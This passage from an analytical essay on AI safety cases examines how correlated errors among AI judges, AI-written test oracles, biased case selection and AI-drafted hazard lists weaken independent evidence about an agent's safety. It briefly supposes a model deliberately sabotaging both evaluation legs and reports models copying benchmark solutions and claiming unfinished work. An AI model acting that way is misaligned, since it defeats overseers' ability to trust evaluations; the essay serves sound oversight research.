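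Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure of overlapping mistakes that also takes into account the probabilities models assign to each answer. It is therefore risky to expect better models to solve the problem, because although they may make fewer mistakes, a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

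Models from different companies may also share an origin. A Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A safety case that listed these models as two sources would probably be counting one source twice.

The comparison with guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so people taking the same test would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. The figures show that models are far from independent, but not that they are more alike than people are.

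For an oracle, though, the reason two models agree matters little. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the other models' answers. The marking model scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. If the agent and the AI oracle both misread a permission in the same way, the oracle will approve the breach.

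More recent results on specialised material look similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark on the Colombian legal system, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

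### Nine judges with about two votes

Companies often use several AI models as a panel of judges, and the company in the agent example might do something similar after its first oracle fails. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

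The main task was to read two short statements and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs from a collection in which 100 people had labelled each pair, and treated the label most people chose as correct. He recorded which pairs each model got wrong and calculated how strongly those errors correlated between models. Converting the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, he found that the nine models were equivalent to 2.18.

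All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges with the same individual abilities.

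Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent judges. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two further sets of statements and a task of choosing the better of two responses, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges.

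The numbers differ somewhat for other panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, are equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

These studies disagree about whether using different model families helps. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so a new family added more information than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap, about 0.44 versus 0.39. The studies also disagree about whether a panel is worth having, since the *SynthAVE* panel beat every one of its members. They agree that the number of judges greatly overstates the evidence, and none of the panels provided as much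 evidence as four independent judges would.

Suppose the company discards its first AI oracle and has a model from another supplier reread the 4,603 logs. If the new model also finds no breach, the company learns something, but much less than it would from an independent reader, because the new model may miss breaches in the same logs as the old one, and for the same reasons.

A checker that sees someone else's conclusion before reaching its own may also adopt that conclusion's errors. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources in more than ten million trials. The models accepted a wrong answer more readily if they were already inclined to give it. They also often adopted answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them, and did so 93% to 100% of the time in problems about logical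 constraints. An AI reviewer is therefore weakest against the errors it would have made itself, and it may accept an error even when it is able to recognise it.

### What the comparisons with people measure

Kohli also estimated how independent people are on the same items. He simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the 100 human labels for each item. These panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. He takes this as a sign that the shortage of independence is specific to AI judges.

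This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the people being compared with the models also determined the correct answers. If most of them misread an item in the same way, their misreading was scored as correct. The method therefore can't detect mistakes that most people share, and those mistakes would make a human panel less independent.

Kohli's results are better evidence on a different question, whether models and people find the same items hard. He sorted the items by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, and calculated that the models' errors would have a correlation of 0.06 if that kind of difficulty were the only cause. The actual correlation was 0.39. Finer sorting explained more, but across his datasets at least 66% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the models' shared failure therefore had some cause other than the ambiguity that divided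 people. The models all tended to label items as contradictions where most people saw none, which accounted for about half of the wrong labels on the items that all nine missed.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their hiring test. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, labelled 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand, and compared each model's ratings with the human ones. For an average pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, so the models tended to make similar errors relative to people. This test also treated the human ratings as the truth, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

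Neither study measures the overlap between human and AI mistakes that matters for a safety case. Measuring it would require people and models to work separately on the same items, with correct answers that come from neither group. For code review, researchers could plant known faults in a program and count how many both a person and a model miss. For test writing, they could run human-written and AI-written tests on the same faulty programs and see which faults both sets miss. For research checking, they could use papers with errors that have since been confirmed.

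None of the studies described here measured *r* between a human leg and an AI leg on any of the three tasks. Kohli warns that correlations between models may differ in code review. He also leaves open whether panels that mix humans with models would be more independent.

### Do models inherit human blind spots?

Without that measurement, people have to argue from how humans and models work. The case for treating them as diverse is that they share very little machinery. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, list what can make two AI systems fail together: the underlying model, the data used to adjust its behaviour, its tools, its safety filters and the computers it runs on. A human who repeats a check personally shares none of these with the AI system. A trick that hijacks an agent may also fool a monitor built on the same model, but there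 is no particular reason it should fool a person.

One reason to expect shared mistakes is that models learn from human work. If many programmers confuse angles with their cosines, the code and textbooks that a model learns from will contain that confusion. Developers then adjust models using people's approval of their answers. An answer with an error the raters can't see gets the same approval as a correct one, so this training does nothing to remove the error and may reward the model for making it sound convincing. If models do pick up common human errors in this way, Kawada and Kellis's finding implies that an AI reviewer would be most likely to accept a person's mistake when it is the kind that many people make.

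Even without inheritance, people and models may struggle with the same things, and a list of the components they share would not show this. A badly worded requirement is a problem for any reader, and nobody can test for a hazard that left no trace in the documents. Ghanem and Al-Bander model an audit using a method from the engineering of common-cause failures, and they assign zero correlation to two reviewers with no components in common. They say this is an assumption, because such reviewers can still miss the same hard inputs.

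The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different kinds of mistake. Kohli's results are evidence that people and models make different mistakes in quick judgments about short statements, where models have peculiar habits that most people lack. A human who rereads the AI oracle's rulings would probably catch many of these errors, such as ignoring the last pages of a long log. The argument from inheritance is about misconceptions widespread among people. Kohli's results can't count against it, since any widespread misconception counts as correct in his answer key.

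The legs of a safety case are more vulnerable to misconceptions than to slips. Their most important assumptions are that the specification is right, that the test tasks resemble the real work, and that the red team thought of the right kinds of pressure. Mistakes about these come from misunderstanding the deployment, and a person and a model working from the same documents could easily make the same ones.

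A company that pairs a human leg with an AI leg can therefore reasonably hope for more diversity than it would get from two AI models, but it has no measurement to justify assuming that the legs are independent.

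## Is a human-built leg still independent if AI wrote the test harness or chose the cases?

Turning the red team's idea for an attack into the number in its report takes a lot of routine work, which people readily hand to an AI system. If they handed it to the system that the company no longer trusts, some of the doubt about the automated tests also applies to the red team's results.

### From a test idea to a reported number

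Suppose a tester suspects that the agent will use a password left in a support ticket. The team adds her idea to a list of 600 possible attacks. It has time for only 240, so someone chooses which to run. A harness then builds a copy of the company's network, plants the password and gives the agent the ticket, while a logger records what the agent does. An oracle checks whether the agent overstepped, and a grader rates how serious any breach was. Someone then adds up the results and reports no breaches in 240 attempts.

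The tester could honestly sign that report even if an AI system had done every step after the idea. The table gives an example of what might have gone wrong at each step.

| Step | Example of an error | Would the tester notice? | Could it reach the automated tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case selection | The 240 attempts include no attacks through backups | Probably not, because she sees only the attempts that ran | Yes, if the same system chose the 4,603 tasks |
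| Harness | The password is in a folder that the agent can't open | Only if she checks that the agent can reach it | Yes, if both legs share the set-up code |
| Logging | The log leaves out database calls from background processes | Not by reading the log | Yes, if both legs share the logger |
| Oracle | Reading a backup of the customer database counts as permitted | Only if she compares the oracle with the written policy | Yes, if the two oracles have a common origin |
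| Grading | A real breach gets the label "blocked attempt" | Yes, if she rereads the log | Yes, if both legs share the grader |
| Summary | The total of 240 includes 31 attempts that crashed at the start | Yes, if she recounts | Usually not, because each leg has its own total |

A tester who still has complete logs can correct a wrong grade or total, and can apply a better oracle to the same runs. But the tester can't use those logs to find out how the agent would have responded to an attack that nobody ran, or what it would have done with a password it never had a chance to find.

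### Harness faults that look like good behaviour

In a safety test, a broken harness often makes the agent look safe. If the agent can't open the folder with the password in it, it can't misuse the password, and the result is the same as if it had had access and left the password alone. The tester could check for this fault by replacing the agent with a simple script that always takes the password. If the harness then reports no breach, its clean results are very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

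A harness can also leave solutions where the tested model can find them. SWE-bench Pro is a set of tasks in which AI models change the code of real software projects and hidden tests check the result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code worked, so checking the code alone would not have exposed the copying.

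A harness can run perfectly and still apply a bad standard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates the question of whether the checking software ran properly on the right piece of work from the question of whether its verdicts can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Engineers can answer the first by looking for crashes and version mismatches. The second depends on where the harness's standard of correct behaviour came from.

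### Tests written from faulty code

AI tools often infer what a program should do from the program they are testing. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveys 20 methods for generating oracles with language models. The prompts usually contain the program under test, and in 60% of the methods they include the code of the specific function being tested. If that code has a fault, the oracle may be based on the faulty behaviour instead of the intended behaviour.

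Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects and introduced 60,780 faults through small alterations to the code. They kept only those that a project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote tests for the faulty versions without seeing the correct ones.

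Running each test on the faulty and correct versions showed whether it revealed the fault. A test reveals the fault if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the correct one. Charoosaei and colleagues call a test "fault-enforcing" if it does the reverse, because code must have the fault to pass it.

| Project | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests | Same result on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
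| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 80.5% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 78.4% |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error. Anyone who later repaired the fault would see this test fail and might conclude that the repair had broken something.

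The share of revealing tests would be even lower in ordinary use. Charoosaei and colleagues kept failing tests so that they could count them, but tools of this kind normally keep a test only if it passes on the code they have been given, and repair or discard the rest. A test that reveals a fault in that code has to fail on it, so this rule removes the tests that a safety case needs.

The problem also persisted over time. Of 2,480 fault-enforcing tests followed through later changes to the projects, 83% to 91%, depending on the project, still enforced their fault at the end. Nearly all the others stopped doing so because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

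These results come from artificial faults and one small model, and real faults may behave differently. Charoosaei and colleagues did not test a stronger model, which might recognise more faults, but they suspect it might also follow the instruction to produce passing tests better. Older tools that copied expected results from a running program had the same weakness, so it is not unique to language models.

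An obvious remedy is to hide the code from the model that writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs, either from the task description alone or in the same session in which the model had produced the faulty program. Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, and tests written with the program in the session history caught about 14%. Both figures are low partly because the study concentrated on faults that were hard to find.

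All five models did worse after seeing the code, and asking them to reason step by step or verify their own tests did not close the gap. Once the code was visible, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. The models seem to have relied more on the code than on the description to decide what the program should do.

A reviewer would not have noticed the problem from coverage, the usual measure of a test suite. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and it averaged between about 95% and 99% with either method. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found that coverage of buggy code is a poor guide to whether the tests will catch the bug.

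Dong Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found this effect with earlier models in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*. On 41 examples from real projects, tests caught 13.5% of the bugs when the model was given correct code and 7.1% when it was given incorrect code.

Working from requirements does help. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), models caught 18.2% of the faults on one set of problems and 23.5% on another when they aimed to cover the program's code, compared with 48.9% and 57.4% when they aimed to cover the task description. The code-guided tests triggered about three times as many faults as they caught, so they often ran the faulty behaviour and still passed. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models written requirements and no code, and the resulting oracles agreed more with the requirements than with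 the program. But the study covered only ten real bugs, and the results varied a lot between bugs and between models.

A written requirement doesn't make an oracle reliable either. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger the faults, but the resulting tests caught at most about 30% of those faults.

The red team could have this problem without noticing. Suppose the company's written policy forbids the agent from reading any copy of the customer database, but an engineer has mistakenly given it access to the backups. If an AI tool writes the team's oracle from the permission settings, the oracle will count reading a backup as permitted. If the oracle for the automated tests also came from those settings, both legs will miss the breach, even if different AI models wrote the two oracles in different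 code.

### Oracles that check only the outcome

An oracle can also follow the right policy but examine too little of the run. Xiaowei Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives an example from a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a simulated phone company. An agent reads that the contract for a phone line has ended but restores the line anyway. It still passes because the benchmark's oracle checks whether the task reached the expected outcome, not whether the agent broke a rule on the way.

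That oracle flagged 231 of 456 recorded runs. Adding a program that checked each whole run against written rules raised the total to 391, and two further methods raised it to 407. Huang warns that the remaining 49 runs are not evidence of compliance, because they may break rules that none of the methods covered.

The company's oracle might therefore report no breaches simply because every ticket ended in the right state. A tester who read only the verdicts would miss the agent opening the customer database along the way, which someone watching it work would probably notice.

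### Human-written oracles fail too

Replacing the AI tool with a person doesn't guarantee a sound oracle. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove flawed problems from an older collection of real programming tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of those 500 problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

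The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details of one particular solution. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not examine the other 362.

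These tests mostly rejected good work, whereas a fault-enforcing test accepts bad work. Either mistake can be dangerous, depending on the claim. If a developer argues that a model is too weak to do a harmful task, tests that reject correct solutions make the model look safer than it is. For the company's claim about its agent, the danger is an oracle that misses breaches.

However, the human and AI oracles went wrong in similar ways. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro, explains that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers write them to check one specific change. Like the AI-written tests, these tests use an existing program as the standard. The red team therefore needs to know both whether a person wrote its oracle and what the writer treated as correct.

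Who wrote the test oracle still affects how dependent the legs are. An AI system that works on both legs can introduce the same mistake into each of them. Two groups of people can also make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, but each group has to make it separately.

### When someone else chooses the sample

Even with a perfect oracle, tests can support a false claim if the cases are wrong. Testing supports a failure rate only for the population of tasks that the cases represent, and an AI system that picks the cases determines that population.

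Suppose 95% of the agent's real tasks are routine and 5% involve stored passwords. The agent oversteps in one routine task in 10,000 and in one password task in 20. Its overall rate is:

(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0026

That is 2.6 breaches per thousand tasks, so the company's claim of fewer than one per thousand is false. Now suppose an AI system chooses the 4,603 test tasks and includes only 20 that involve passwords, perhaps because they take longer to set up.

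| Sample of 4,603 tasks | Password tasks | Chance of a run with no breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the AI system | 20 | 23% |
| Same mix as the real work | 230 | About 1 in 200,000 |

With the AI system's sample, the company has nearly a one-in-four chance of seeing no oversteps and claiming 99% confidence in something untrue. This can happen even if the oracle makes no mistakes. The agent would overstep less than once in a thousand tasks if its work looked like the sample.

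If the company knows the real proportions, it can weight the two groups separately, but it will find that it has learned little. With 99% confidence, twenty clean password tasks rule out only breach rates above about 21% on tasks of that kind. Password tasks are 5% of the work, so they could still be causing about ten breaches per thousand tasks overall. To bring that upper limit below one per thousand, the company would need about 228 clean password tasks, even if routine tasks never caused a breach.

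This correction works only if someone has recognised password tasks as a separate group. If the AI system also sorted the tasks into categories and labelled the password tasks "routine", the weighted result would be no better than the original.

A sample with the right proportions can also contain too few important cases. Jarmak describes 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains only two defective items, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Taking extra items from the rare groups measures each group better, but someone then has to reweight the results before quoting an overall rate.

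The red team chooses attacks for their difficulty rather than to estimate a rate, so its leg depends on covering the kinds of pressure that the agent will meet. If an AI system ranked the 600 ideas by apparent realism and placed every attack that went through a backup near the bottom, the 240 attempts would provide no evidence about backups. The tester would see 240 sensible attacks and would need the whole list to discover what was missing. If the same system also rated backups unrealistic when it picked the automated tasks, the two legs would share this gap despite using separate harnesses and oracles.

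In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, people reviewed a sample that software had selected. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each of the 286, forming their own view before they looked at the automated analysis. They identified 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents under human supervision identified 200.

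The order of work protected the engineers from adopting the software's conclusions, but they could not catch broken tasks the software had missed, because they never saw the other 445 tasks. Their 34.1% figure counts all 445 as sound. Having the engineers review a random sample of them would have given an estimate of how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the entire set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, which also counts tasks that were too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem OpenAI's human reviewers chose most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature. The review by AI agents found this problem, which lets bad work pass, in only 4.1% of tasks, the largest difference between the human and automated reviews.

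### Logs, grades and totals

A log contains only what its code was written to record. An AI-written logger might record the agent's own account of its actions instead of the actions themselves. Jarmak reports on a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted finished work every time but, according to an external oracle, solved only 44% of the tasks. A log of submissions would have given that model a perfect record. To detect an error like this, the tester needs a record from outside the harness, such as the database's own list of who connected to it.

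Grading errors are easier to correct, but even a few can change a score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, corrects the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. An improved detection method had found three more cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

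An AI grader can have an excellent record on ordinary benchmarks and still be too inaccurate for claims about rare failures. A difference of 0.24 percentage points wouldn't matter to someone choosing between models. But if three cases make up 0.24%, the test had about 1,250 questions. Three missed breaches in 1,250 agent tasks would be a rate of 2.4 per thousand, which is enough to overturn the company's claim.

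A grader can also pass errors from one leg to the other through the examples people use to build or check it. In Huang's study, a monitor that looked for early signs of failure flagged 161 of the same runs as the benchmark's oracle, when about 93 would be expected if the two were independent. This overlap isn't independent confirmation because the two had shared labels, and Huang counts such sources as one. If the red team had tuned its grader on the discredited oracle's rulings, the grader and the oracle would also count as one source.

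Errors in the summary usually affect only one leg, and they often involve the number of attempts counted. If 31 of the 240 attempts crashed before the agent saw the ticket, "no breach in 240 attempts" should read "no breach in 209". An AI summary might also drop a qualification, such as the tester's note that she could not get the backup attacks to run. She would notice the omission if she checked the summary against her notes, but someone who later reads only the safety case would have no reason to suspect it.

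The danger increases when one system does several of these jobs. Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, consider a model that writes a procedure for an agent, works out what the procedure should achieve, generates examples and then judges the results. If the model misunderstands the goal, every favourable result can come from that one misunderstanding. They classify such a test suite as dependent evidence rather than independent confirmation. Their argument includes no experiments, but it fits what Konstantinou and colleagues found when one model wrote both a program and its tests.

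### When a model works on its own evaluation

AI developers already use their models this way. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a LessWrong post, cites the Opus 4.6 system card, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 under time pressure to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, through its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of this in the card.

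The disclosure drew criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6* relays AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's concern about how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models did, and describes the model as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude". Because of Claude's role, a reader can't treat the evaluations as independent of the model just because Anthropic's staff ran them. None of this is evidence that a particular result was wrong, and outsiders could not have raised the question without the disclosure.

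The practice continued with Claude Mythos Preview. According to an online summary of Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 was one of the judges that scored the newer model's mathematical proofs, and it also served as a grader and a reviewer of transcripts. Using an older model keeps the new one from grading itself, but different models often make the same mistakes.

The errors described so far could all be accidents. An accidental error spreads from one leg to the other only through something they share, such as code, a standard or a sample. But a model with access to both legs could deliberately introduce different faults into each, sharing no code, so that both gave the same reassuring answer. Comparing the two harnesses would reveal nothing suspicious. To judge whether this could have happened, the company would need to know what the AI system had permission to change, as well as which parts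 the legs share.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 separates the claim about what the alignment assessment found from the claim that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. The second claim rests partly on the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That support weakens as models improve, so a developer can't simply reuse it for the next model. Records showing that the AI system never had permission to change the red team's test harness would be better evidence, because they would hold however capable the system was.

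## What if AI framed the hazards that every leg addresses?

Even if the company's records show that the discredited AI system never touched the red team's harness, cases or oracle, the system may still have chosen the harms, causes and conditions that both legs address. This choice is called the hazard framing. If the framing is wrong, the agent can be unsafe even when every test result is correct.

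### Sound legs under an incomplete list

Suppose the list contains three harms: the agent reads the customer database, changes code outside its repository, or deletes files. Both legs test for these harms, and both are sound. The agent oversteps its permissions in fewer than one task in a thousand. But support tickets often contain customers' home addresses, and the agent sometimes copies a ticket as sample data into the repository, where outside contractors can read it. This breaks no rule, because the agent has permission to read tickets and to write to the repository.

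A better oracle can correct a faulty one's rulings, but even a perfect oracle would find no breach here, because the claim the company tested, that the agent keeps to its permissions, is true. The mistake is to infer from this that the agent is safe.

Adding legs doesn't repair that step. Let *t* be the company's confidence in the tested claim. Let *f* be its confidence in the frame, meaning the probability that an agent that keeps to its permissions is also safe. Then:

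confidence that the agent is safe ≥ *t* × *f*

The formula does not require the two to be independent, because *f* is already conditional on the tested claim being true. The table shows the result for two values of *f*.

| Evidence for the tested claim | *t* | Safe, if *f* is 90% | Safe, if *f* is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leg | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| Two legs | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| Unlimited sound legs | 100% | 90% | 95% |

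With *f* at 90%, the second leg adds about four and a half percentage points, and all further legs together add less than one more point. Raising *f* to 95% adds about five points. In the earlier formula for two legs, both legs assume the frame is right, so *r* includes the full probability that it is wrong.

If the company trusted the list only because it trusted the AI system, *f* falls when the company loses that trust. Confidence that the agent is safe then falls too, even though no test result has changed.

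### What language models leave out

Engineers have several methods for drawing up hazard lists, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts describe a system as a set of controllers that issue commands, then ask how each command could cause harm, for instance if a controller fails to give it or stops it too soon. They call these cases unsafe control actions. An example would be the company's agent saving a file that contains a customer's address.

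In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber ran an early test of whether a language model could help with hazard analysis. The model proposed unsafe control actions for a simple water heater and scenarios that could cause them, and two analysts experienced in STPA judged its responses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, reports that the analysts found useful information in 64% of the responses.

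Later results that Siddique summarises are less favourable. S. Qi and colleagues tried four models on HAZOP, a method from the process industries, and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. These figures measure errors in what the models wrote, which an expert can see and strike out, but not how many hazards the models omitted.

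Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with human experts on a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to work without human intervention, but that it might outperform experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Its output also tended to be less comprehensive, which is the more worrying fault here because every leg could miss a hazard left off the shared list.

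In the largest comparison, *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 automotive hazard analyses that certified safety engineers had produced in industrial projects. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a malfunction and a driving situation. Each model described the accident that could follow, named the people at risk and rated the danger. Another AI model scored the descriptions against the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed well with experts' scores on a sample of 180.

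The models were good at naming the people at risk. When the prompt included worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1. But no model scored above 0.2 for explaining how the malfunction would lead to an accident in that situation. They often left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and nearby traffic.

Some of these omissions may be due to details missing from the models' input. In one published example, the engineers described a downhill road and a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The scenario printed by Wu and colleagues includes the distance but not the slope, so the model may have been marked down for omitting a slope that was not in its input.

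A hazard can also disappear from a safety case after someone has listed it. Under the car industry's standard, engineers rate how often a situation arises, how badly it could hurt people and how easily the driver could avoid harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, or a lower category, QM, which requires only ordinary quality management. With worked examples in the prompt, the nine models wrongly put 14.9% of the hazards that engineers had rated A to C into the QM category. When the prompt also asked them to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. If a team tests only the hazards above QM, a wrong QM rating has the same effect as leaving the hazard off the list.

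The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 for the final safety level, on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A simple rule-based program scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a similar weakness in cybersecurity, where five models followed the general trend of human ratings but were less sensitive than experts to subtle risks.

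Every case in SAFARI begins with the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force nobody asked for, so the benchmark measures how well models describe and rate a known problem. The company's difficulty is different because nobody told the AI system that addresses might leak through the repository.

### Do people add hazards to an AI-made list?

The usual safeguard is to have experts check the AI system's output. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), a tool generates hazard scenarios from aviation safety reports, and experts review and classify every scenario before accepting it into any document relevant to certification. This review should catch many hazards that the model invented, but it doesn't directly address hazards that the model omitted. Experts have to think of those unprompted, and reading the AI system's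 list first may make that less likely.

Siddique argues that a hazard list written by an AI system narrows reviewers' thinking, an effect called the "competence shadow". Reviewers start to think in the list's categories and spend their time checking its entries instead of searching for other hazards. They doubt hazards they found themselves if the AI system didn't list them. Managers who have seen the AI system finish in minutes also give reviewers less time.

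In Siddique's numerical example, an expert working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI system finds 65%. An expert who reads the AI system's list first keeps only about 10% of the ability to find what it missed, so together they find:

0.65 + (0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

That is well below the 85% the expert would have found alone. If the list had no effect on the expert, and the expert's misses were independent of the AI's, together they would find about 95%.

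The 10% is the product of four guesses that Siddique calls illustrative. The guess about attention lowers that figure the most. It assumes that a reviewer who spends 30% of the effort searching for new hazards keeps 30% of the ability to find them. That is probably too pessimistic, since people tend to find the obvious hazards early in a search.

The closest experiment concerns code review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and had 29 professional developers review them. For some reviews the developers started from scratch, and for others they started from a review that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4. The ChatGPT reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch.

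If the developers had kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings and then found half of the remaining problems, they would have reported about 71%. They may have fallen short partly because the problems ChatGPT missed were also harder for people to find. But their attention also shifted to the lines ChatGPT had flagged, which drew most of their comments. Their reviews covered 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. They also reported more minor problems.

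In a third arrangement, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a review that contained every planted problem and told them an AI system had generated it. These developers usually reported all the problems. A final review was therefore about as complete as the one the developer started from.

This experiment supports part of Siddique's theory. Developers who saw an AI-made list added little to it, but they did no worse than those who worked alone. The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each arrangement, and used a model now several generations old. It remains a standard reference, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites it as a reason not to trust AI-written reviews too much.

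Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), designers who saw AI-generated images while sketching a chatbot's avatar produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than designers who did not see any. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI system's abilities.

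However, people don't always adopt the ideas they see. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants who saw seven AI-generated ideas in each round submitted just over five, possibly because they preferred to think of their own. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that AI suggestions can either fixate people on an idea or free them from one they were already stuck on.

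The code-review result suggests that an expert's signature on an AI-made hazard list is much better evidence that the entries are right than that the list is complete. That result is the best available guide, since none of these experiments had safety engineers list hazards with and without an AI-made list in front of them.

### How outside reviewers challenged DeepMind's frame

People can also question a frame after they have seen it. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument assumes that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then presents test results to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.

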